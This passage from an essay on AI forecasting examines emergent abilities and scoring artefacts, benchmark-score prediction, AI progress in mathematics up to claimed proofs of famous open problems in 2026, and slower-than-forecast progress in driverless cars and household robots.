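Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, then:

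chance of a fully correct answer = p¹⁰

| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers | Average wrong tokens out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The left column rises steadily as the right column falls. The middle column makes the ability seem to appear suddenly. A small test exaggerates this effect, because a model with a true score of 0.1% has about a 91% chance of getting all 100 problems wrong.

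Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on models from the GPT-3 family. When they gave partial credit for the same arithmetic answers, the jump became a smooth rise. When they kept strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of some 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match. The other gives full marks in multiple choice if the right option gets the highest probability, so with two options, raising the right one's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from zero to one. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped on several tests under the multiple-choice rule, but not under the Brier score, which changes gradually as the probabilities change.

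Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. They found that on six of the tasks where scores jumped, loss improved well before the scores did. But they could not tell from the loss at what model size the scores would jump. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei also argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, pointed out that the abilities stay unpredictable if nobody can say in advance which scores will jump, and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic thought that some jumps remain even under smooth measures.

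Both sides are partly right when it comes to forecasting. People mostly forecast the middle column, because it decides whether a system is useful, and a jump there is a real surprise to anyone who extended the flat part of the curve. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" did this in 2021. According to Planned Obsolescence, it found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. All-or-nothing marking may have contributed to forecasts of MATH accuracy being far too low the following year, although Minerva's new methods could equally explain the error.

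Schaeffer and colleagues' remedy for forecasters is to extrapolate the left column and then take the tenth power, but this only works for a task that somebody is already measuring. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, separate claims about sharp improvement from claims about abilities that a model was not specifically trained for. In-context learning falls mainly in the second category, so a smoother score would not have led anyone in 2018 to look for it.

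### Predicting scores in advance

Researchers have since got better at predicting scores on known tests, but unevenly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. The pattern could also depend on the experimental set-up. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a smooth curve in another's.

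Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful with a single formula that goes straight from training compute C to accuracy Q:

−log(Q) = A ÷ C^α

Here A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. On 12 benchmarks, the formula predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute to within about 2 points on average. The error was largest, at 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar average error, 1.99 points over 66 tasks, for a neural network that learned to extend the curves without a fixed formula.

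These methods need a curve to extend. Krajewski and colleagues left out any model that scored less than 5 points above chance, which is exactly where the surprising abilities are hiding. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way round this. They help small models with part of a worked solution, so that the models score above zero, and vary the amount of help. In its simplest form, their curve is:

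accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(aC + bH + c))

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Help acts much like extra compute, so small models given hints show how larger models will perform without them. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for performance without hints. In the best example, results from models with at most a thousandth of a large model's compute predicted its 25.9% score on GSM8K to within 3 points, while the standard method was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

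That is a big improvement, and it weakens the case that jumps are unpredictable in principle. But the large models already existed, so these are tests on held-out results rather than forecasts. The method also requires worked solutions, which open mathematical problems don't have.

A date forecast must also account for changes in developers' methods from year to year. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best score that developers could realistically reach with a given amount of training compute, then checked the estimate against later models. The estimate held up on four of six tests, but newer models kept beating it on hard mathematics problems. A forecaster who had known exactly how much compute was coming would still have predicted too low a score in mathematics, one of the areas where tournament forecasters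 made their largest errors.

### What unasked abilities do to the count

Asterisk's grading of the 2016 survey found six milestones that were reached early and six that were reached late. Neither group includes in-context learning or the other abilities, some of them harmful, that people discovered by typing into language models. Surveys and tournaments therefore understate how often AI abilities have surprised people by appearing at all.

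Adding the missing cases to the tally would create a different error. Suppose someone adds ten abilities that nobody had forecast and counts them all as "early" because people would have expected them much later, if at all. The tally becomes 16 early and 6 late, even though the forecasts are no less accurate than before. Surprises of this kind are nearly all early, whatever forecasters' real bias, because nobody notices when an ability that nobody asked about fails to arrive.

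There are a few exceptions. GPT-3 could write a passable news article but could not read a word spelled backwards, which would probably have surprised someone who had seen only the articles. People notice a failure like this only when a system does well at something that seems harder, so they rarely notice that a towel-folding robot can't do other tasks.

The robot also shows why surprises about abilities nobody had asked about should cluster, even if forecasters predict progress equally well on every kind of task. A towel-folding machine has few abilities for its owners to discover, while millions of people can try anything they like on a language model. Most of these discoveries will therefore involve language, code and other text-based tasks, and a list of memorable AI surprises will be skewed toward them too. Nobody seems to have counted surprises of this kind, so the size of the effect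 is a guess.

Forecasting tests that don't exist yet is one way to include these abilities in a fair count. About 450 researchers contributed tasks to BIG-Bench, and Wei and colleagues note that on dozens of them even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. A forecaster could predict what share of the next such collection a model will pass. That forecast would cover abilities nobody had named when it was made, and it could turn out too high as well as too low. It would still miss anything the contributors failed to think of, and they may favour tasks that current models find hard.

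## Mathematics: from school competitions to open problems

Nobody forecast in-context learning, but people did forecast when AI would master mathematics at almost every level, from school contests to the most famous open problems. Nearly all of those forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, including many by people who expected faster progress than their colleagues did.

### What changed between 2021 and 2026

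Language models scored about 7% on the MATH benchmark in 2021, and much of their later progress came from writing out intermediate steps. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, too little to solve a hard problem in one step. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step.

One wrong step can ruin a long solution, just as one wrong token ruins an answer under all-or-nothing marking. Raising accuracy per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of a correct 30-step solution from 21% to 74%. A model can therefore solve many more problems if it becomes slightly more reliable, or if it learns to notice a mistake and go back and correct it.

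Models got better at both through reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, which developers were using on a large scale by 2024. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a simple version, the strength of the adjustment for attempt i is:

adjustment = rᵢ − r̄

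Here rᵢ is 1 if the attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong, and r̄ is the average over all attempts. If two of eight attempts are right, training pushes the model towards each right attempt with a strength of 0.75 and away from each wrong one with a strength of 0.25. If all eight fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing, so the method only works on problems that the model can solve some of the time. It doesn't require anyone to write out solutions for the model to copy.

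Developers also began to spend much more computation on each question, by letting models reason for longer or make many attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then with n attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. This only helps if someone can identify the successful attempt, and an unsolved problem has no known answer to check against.

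Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, can do that checking. Here is a Lean proof that the order of addition doesn't matter:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states the theorem, and the part after it is the proof, which here cites a theorem from Lean's library. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a program can check a proof of something nobody knew before. A person still has to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem.

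### Forecasts for an olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed whether an AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

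Christiano's first estimate was below 4%. He thought the hardest olympiad problems, especially those that fit no standard type, would be very difficult for machines. He raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Many geometry problems can be solved by mechanical methods, four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, and an AI would have four contests in which it might get an easy set of problems. He still put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4%, and the chance of a silver or bronze medal at about 20%. He had never worked in the field and said there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

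Yudkowsky gave less detail, saying he would have to look into the question before going much higher than 16%. More broadly, Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict. Christiano wrote that a gold would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view and might raise his own probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

AI won gold in 2025, which was a surprise of 3.6 bits for Christiano and 2.6 bits for Yudkowsky. The difference is only one bit, and Christiano had described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about an unfamiliar subject. The probability was higher on a play-money market for the same question, which stood at 58% soon after it opened, until one bettor pushed it down to 40%. At 40%, the gold would be a surprise of 1.3 bits, although prices on distant questions are unreliable because few people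 want to tie up their money for years.

The most accurate comment on Christiano's post came from a former juror at the Romanian Master of Mathematics contest. He pointed out that a program with a dedicated solver for each standard type of problem might score 35 points on the 2015 olympiad paper without coming close to solving problem 6. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored exactly 35 on that year's paper, and neither solved problem 6.

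| Olympiad | AI result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Four of six problems, silver standard | Experts translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean; two to three days of computation |
| 2025 | 35 of 42 points, gold standard | Ordinary language, within the 4.5-hour limit for each session |
| 2026 | 42 of 42 points | Official judging; seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks |

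But the juror was wrong about the kind of system. DeepMind's 2024 entries, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, were specialised, while the 2025 winners were language models. Google DeepMind (2025) used a version of its general Gemini model and gave it a collection of good solutions and some hints on olympiad problems. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that the company's model had no tools or internet access and did not rely on narrow methods designed for the task (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

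Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the results shocked mathematicians, few of whom had expected AI to get so good so quickly. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If that is right, the gold depended partly on which problems the organisers chose, as Christiano had expected. He had also said in advance that a gold without the hardest problem would change his mind less.

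The same explanation doesn't fit the perfect scores of July 2026. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported the first under official judging, by a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, and other systems matched it. By then forecasters expected AI to do well at the olympiad. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence had put the chance of AI solving that year's hardest problem at about 80%, so a solution would be a surprise of only 0.3 bits.

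### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 as a much harder test. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, said he expected the problems to resist AI for "several years at least". The best models at the time solved about 2% of them.

The record rose to about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, 22 months after the launch. Tao gave no probability or target score, so his remark can't be scored in bits, but it was clearly too pessimistic about AI.

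FrontierMath's design may have made it easier for AI than its difficulty for people suggested. Its problems had definite answers, such as a large number, so that a program could mark them, and the model didn't have to supply a proof. The test was therefore very hard for people but similar in form to the checkable problems on which developers were training their models. It was reasonable to suspect that models would do much worse on research, where nobody knows the answer and the goal is a proof.

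### The open problems of 2026

The first signs that AI might also do research mathematics were modest. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to the ten problems in a test called First Proof. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* reports that four AI systems together gave passing answers to seven. In July a model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed. The conjecture had been open since 1939, and Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

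OpenAI then published solutions to ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI didn't say how many problems its model had failed to solve, which made the results hard to interpret. Other evidence from that August was less impressive. According to Understanding AI, AI had solved only three of the 50 open problems that Epoch AI had collected as a companion to FrontierMath, and those three were among the less interesting. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had solved none in Epoch AI's two hardest categories, and described the Millennium Prize problems as still out of reach.

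That description was out of date within weeks. OpenAI released a solution to one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September. On 6 October it released results on 372 more open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the claims:

- 63% of the problems were fully solved, and another 27% were solved in special cases.
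- 42% came with a complete Lean proof.
- 21% were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs.
- OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others by 10 October, which is a normal rate for new mathematics.

One of the 372 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method always gets at least about 88% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P = NP. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she said that the AI's proof rests on "a completely new bizarre code".

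Some of the answers were as unexpected as the fact that AI had found them. Scott Aaronson and a colleague had posed a problem in quantum computing in 2007, and the AI's solution was the opposite of what most researchers expected. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many results in computer science had depended on the hypothesis. Anthropic posted its own refutation, based on an algorithm that a Claude model had found without human input.

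On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. The hypothesis was 167 years old and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. According to Alpöge, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

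Counting how many problems on a fixed list have been resolved shows the overall pace better than these famous cases do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, which makes the recent rate at least 70 times the earlier average. The previous record for a single year was four. According to a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of the top 300 problems were resolved in 2026, only seven of them by people working without AI.

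Counterexamples, which can be easier to search for than proofs, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This is evidence against the objection that AI mainly finds counterexamples. But the count is weak evidence of the share of problems AI can solve in general, because labs have strong reasons to try the most famous ones first.

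### Why even optimists missed it

Very few people had predicted anything like this. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Todd himself was more bullish than most, but he had put the chance of AI solving a major open problem by December 2027 at 7%, so the result was a surprise of at least 3.8 bits to him. In late September 2026, the mathematician Antonio Auffinger was still warning in *Open problems, open mathematics* that nobody could predict where the field would be even three months later.

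Todd had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and genuinely new insights, a common view with good arguments behind it. Just after the 2025 gold, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought that AI would struggle with long-term planning and consistency, and that research offered little data and no clear reward to train on. He was assessing what the gold had shown and wasn't making a firm forecast, since he said these obstacles might soon disappear, and the proof came 16 months later.

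The gap that Todd and Litt described was real. In late summer 2026, models could solve nearly all of FrontierMath but only 6% of Epoch AI's open problems. Forecasters overestimated how long AI would take to cross that gap. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected almost ten years between AI matching the best Putnam entrants and AI routinely proving publishable theorems, but it took about one year.

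Part of the mistake was probably judging a problem's difficulty by how long people need to solve it. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of the October results took about three hours of computing on an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. A problem can take mathematicians years because few people work on it or because the right idea comes from a distant field, even when the solution is short. One of OpenAI's solutions used a trick that the mathematician Roman Sauer had brought over from another area of mathematics for his own research. The same trick appeared in the solution to a second problem, though Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the two problems could hardly have been more different.

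A model that has read most of the published literature has an advantage in this kind of work that forecasters would have missed if they thought of research as pure originality. But borrowed tricks can't be the whole explanation. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt had also named a lack of creativity as an obstacle, and Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof suggests that at least one model has invented something new.

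Forecasters may also have paid too little attention to the number of attempts. A model that usually fails can still make progress on hundreds of problems if a company can afford to try thousands. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and it made progress on only 9%, counting partial solutions. A mathematician who tested it on one favourite problem would most likely have seen it fail and concluded that AI was no threat to research. But if the failures cost about as much as the successes, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which is little for a large AI company.

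Lean may have reduced the problem of unclear rewards that Litt raised, since a proof checker can check a proof even when the problem was previously unsolved. How much it helped is hard to tell, because more than half of the October results came without a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of them.

### What still seems harder

Besides solving problems, mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking and invent the definitions and theories that make answers easy to find. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem from his own work whose proof takes only a few pages once the right preliminaries are in place. A count of solved problems would include the theorem but not the work of developing those preliminaries.

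The results of 2026 are weak evidence about these abilities in either direction. People had posed all of the famous problems, often decades earlier, and OpenAI chose which ones to give its model. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the problem and steered the search. Nobody has run a comparable test of how well AI chooses problems, so these results don't show that it would choose badly.

There is better evidence that AI explains its results poorly. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that almost no human had understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and found that it included irrelevant citations and scattered its key claims throughout. Alpöge tried to produce a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis but gave up on a draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero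 (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, consider this a fatal flaw. They argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that hundreds of unreadable proofs use up the limited attention available for that work. The argument is strong on what mathematics is for, but weaker as a claim about what AI can't do. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the Unique Games proof established, the model pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper.

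## Where forecasts ran ahead of events: physical work, driving and the workplace

AI reached most goals in mathematics sooner than forecasters expected. Driverless cars, household robots and AI's effects on jobs have mostly come later than people predicted, or have not come at all. Some of these missed forecasts concern ability (whether a machine can do the task at all), some concern reliability (whether it succeeds nearly every time in conditions nobody arranged for it), and the rest concern adoption (how widely people use a machine that works).

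### Early optimism, 1957 to 1970

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk, published with Allen Newell the following year, that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. That took 40 years, a ratio error of 4, about twice the figure for laundry folding so far. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

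Muehlhauser (2016) investigated whether such optimism was typical by reading histories of the field and tracing its best-known predictions back to their sources. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how much there was. In 1970, for example, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article had other obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

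Simon claimed in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within 20 years, but he went on to say that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, including some manual work. He was far too optimistic about the pace, but he correctly identified one kind of work that would be hard to automate.

Most early AI papers contained no dated forecasts, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to publish one. In the earliest survey he found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, which was roughly as optimistic as the famous quotations, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years, or after 2022. The survey came near the end of the optimistic period, though,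 so opinion may have been more optimistic ten years earlier.

### Driverless cars

In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car in a commercial ride service by 2021, but it did not. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true, according to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

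The 18 forecasts weren't independent. If they had been, and each had had an even chance of coming true, the chance of them all failing would have been about one in 260,000. They are also a poor sample of expert opinion, because Brooks collected them to show how strong the hype was and they came from people with cars to sell. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious. Their median date for AI to outperform truck drivers was about 2027, so that forecast can't be late yet.

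Some of the predictions were also vague. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, let selected members of the public ride in its cars in Phoenix in 2017, with a safety driver on board. That arguably meets Brin's deadline, although most people who heard him probably expected more.

### How far the service has spread

Waymo's driverless service is well past the experimental stage. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in the spring of 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). In September it opened to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The following month, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone could hail a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250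 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported further growth in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo still makes optimistic forecasts. It provided over 14 million trips in 2025, and at the end of that year Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Waymo (2026) repeated the forecast in February.

That now looks difficult. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of official figures in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. This was a record, but only 8% above the April peak. California had about two-thirds of Waymo's rides in the spring. If California stays near its September level, weekly rides elsewhere would have to rise from roughly 170,000 in the spring to about 640,000 by the end of December.

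Members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, gave a median forecast that driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The public's median was 12%. If the total number of trips stays the same, driverless rides must double about once a year to reach 20%. Waymo's rides doubled about every seven months between May 2024 and the spring of 2026, so the experts could be right even if growth slows considerably.

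### Why a good demonstration came decades before a taxi

Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. In 2012 he rode safely on a California freeway in a Google prototype. But the public could not hail a driverless taxi in Phoenix until 2020, and San Francisco's service did not open to everyone until 2024.

A demonstration needs one good drive, while evidence of safety takes an enormous number of them. Suppose a car has serious failures at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a company has to drive far enough without a failure for that chance to fall to 5%:

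miles needed = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) put the total for all its cars at 270 million miles. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are far more common, but they must assume that minor crashes are a good guide to fatal ones.

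Waymo estimates that its cars have prevented 841 crashes with injuries. California's data also shows improvement. The collisions Waymo reported in the state fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, even though its cars drove 18% more miles. The cars took longer to become reliable on freeways. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began to return at the end of July.

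Brooks also argues that these cars aren't driverless in the way companies promised. Waymo's remote staff can look at images from a stuck car and tell it what to do, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open. A power cut on 20 December 2025 exposed the weakness of this arrangement by putting out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from staff. The cars met more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

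How often Waymo's cars need remote help is disputed. Brooks says the general belief is every few miles. California's figures show 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter, or about one every 200 miles and four per 100 rides. That count may leave out help given to moving cars, so the two figures might not measure quite the same thing. Stops per mile did not fall from one quarter to the next, so Waymo will need more remote staff as it grows unless the software improves.

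### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now has a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions, and he has graded them every year since. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
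|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024, with remote help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in 14 cities |
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, 2023, by Brooks's reckoning |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None by the summer |
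| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | Not before 2025 | None by the summer |

Most of the predictions on Brooks's list are "not before" dates, which makes his record look better than a similar record of median forecasts would. A prediction that something won't happen before 2032 can fail only if the thing happens before then, so a forecaster who picks late enough dates for everything will have an excellent score for many years. The record does show that Brooks was right to doubt the executives' dates, most of which he thought absurd at the time.

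Brooks's biggest error was in the opposite direction from theirs. He had ruled out a driverless taxi service of a certain kind before 2032. He accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service, which arrived eight years before that date, looks and feels like the one he had in mind, but he puts it in a special category because people help the cars. In his summer 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he decided that services with remote help would count towards his 50-city prediction. By that standard, his San Francisco prediction was too pessimistic.

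He also expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, so that it would have to expand fivefold, to 50, in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo already had 14 by September, so it would need to expand about three and a half times from there. His prediction still looks safe, though by a smaller margin than he thought.

Brooks was most disappointed by home robots. No robot that can handle steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture has appeared, even in a laboratory, and he thinks the staged "homes" in company videos are much easier than real ones. Physical care of elderly people adds another difficulty, because a robot heavy and strong enough to support a person is dangerous if it falls, while a light one can't take the person's weight. Brooks doesn't think more training data will solve this, since it also requires better materials, motors and force sensors.

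### Robots in demonstrations and at work

The speed of progress has surprised other roboticists. In September 2025 Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, such as opening a door with a key and spreading peanut butter. He expected the hardest to take a year or a year and a half. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, and Holson cut his estimate of the wait for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

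He had chosen several of the tasks because he thought they would require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots have none. A person first operates the robot by remote control through hundreds of repetitions of a task, and a model then learns which movements go with which camera images. A camera near the fingers shows how much an object bends or squashes, which lets the model estimate force from the images. Developers have usually trained the model on text and images beforehand, so it starts with some information about what a teapot is for.

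Holson's surprise was about ability, and reliability was much less impressive. The robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across these tasks, according to Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*. They graded robots on 14 tasks in February 2026, using a scale that runs from early research to commercial production:

| Task | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Over 99% reliable, by roboticists' estimates |
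| Delivering food | Pilot | Paying customers, in small zones |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first attempt |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots have done parts of the job separately |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | No general-purpose robot has made pasta or a salad |
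| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | The robot holds the planks and a person drives the screws |

Rivière and Denain think transfer is the main bottleneck. A robot that has learned to use one key in one lock may fail with another lock, and few demonstrations test this. Warehouse owners can avoid much of the problem by arranging the building around the robot. Homes keep changing, and people don't want to retrain a robot whenever they buy something new. Holson says that each step towards handling unfamiliar objects and rooms seems to take about ten times more data.

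The same difference helps explain why robots are better at moving around than at handling objects. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without trouble, but a robot reaching for a glass will miss it by that distance. Small errors in a simulation also matter less for moving around, so this skill is more likely to carry over to the real world when developers train it in simulation.

How reliable a machine must be for a job depends on how much harm a mistake does. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%, or about five failures. In a commercial laundry, the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed inspection. The laundry can refold the other 2,000 or so. Towel folding could therefore become a business with a 1% failure rate, while a driverless car that failed on one trip in 100 would be useless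 if its failures were crashes.

Robots are usually three to ten times slower than people, but this matters less because they can work 20 hours a day, and few owners would mind a slow robot if it worked while the owners were out.

Average success rates depend heavily on the tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports, citing Stanford's AI Index, that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. Robots do much better than they would on a broad test when a company chooses the task and collects data for it, as with the 95% success on T-shirts. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the index, describes AI's move into physical spaces as "still early".

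Running has progressed faster than housework. Only six of 21 humanoid robots finished the first Beijing half-marathon for robots in April 2025, and the winner took 2 hours 40 minutes. A year later, by the organisers' timing, a robot from the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that average pace it would run 5 km in about 12 minutes, which is also faster than any person has run it. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave robots an even chance of beating humans over 5 km by about 2028, counting both wordings of the question. Those surveyed in 2022 gave a date of 2032. Both forecasts look too late, the second more so.

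So not every physical capability has arrived later than forecast. A robot in a road race follows a known route and doesn't have to pick anything up. Brooks similarly says that robots that dance and somersault rehearse their moves for a particular floor and can't walk through an unfamiliar room with a towel on the ground.

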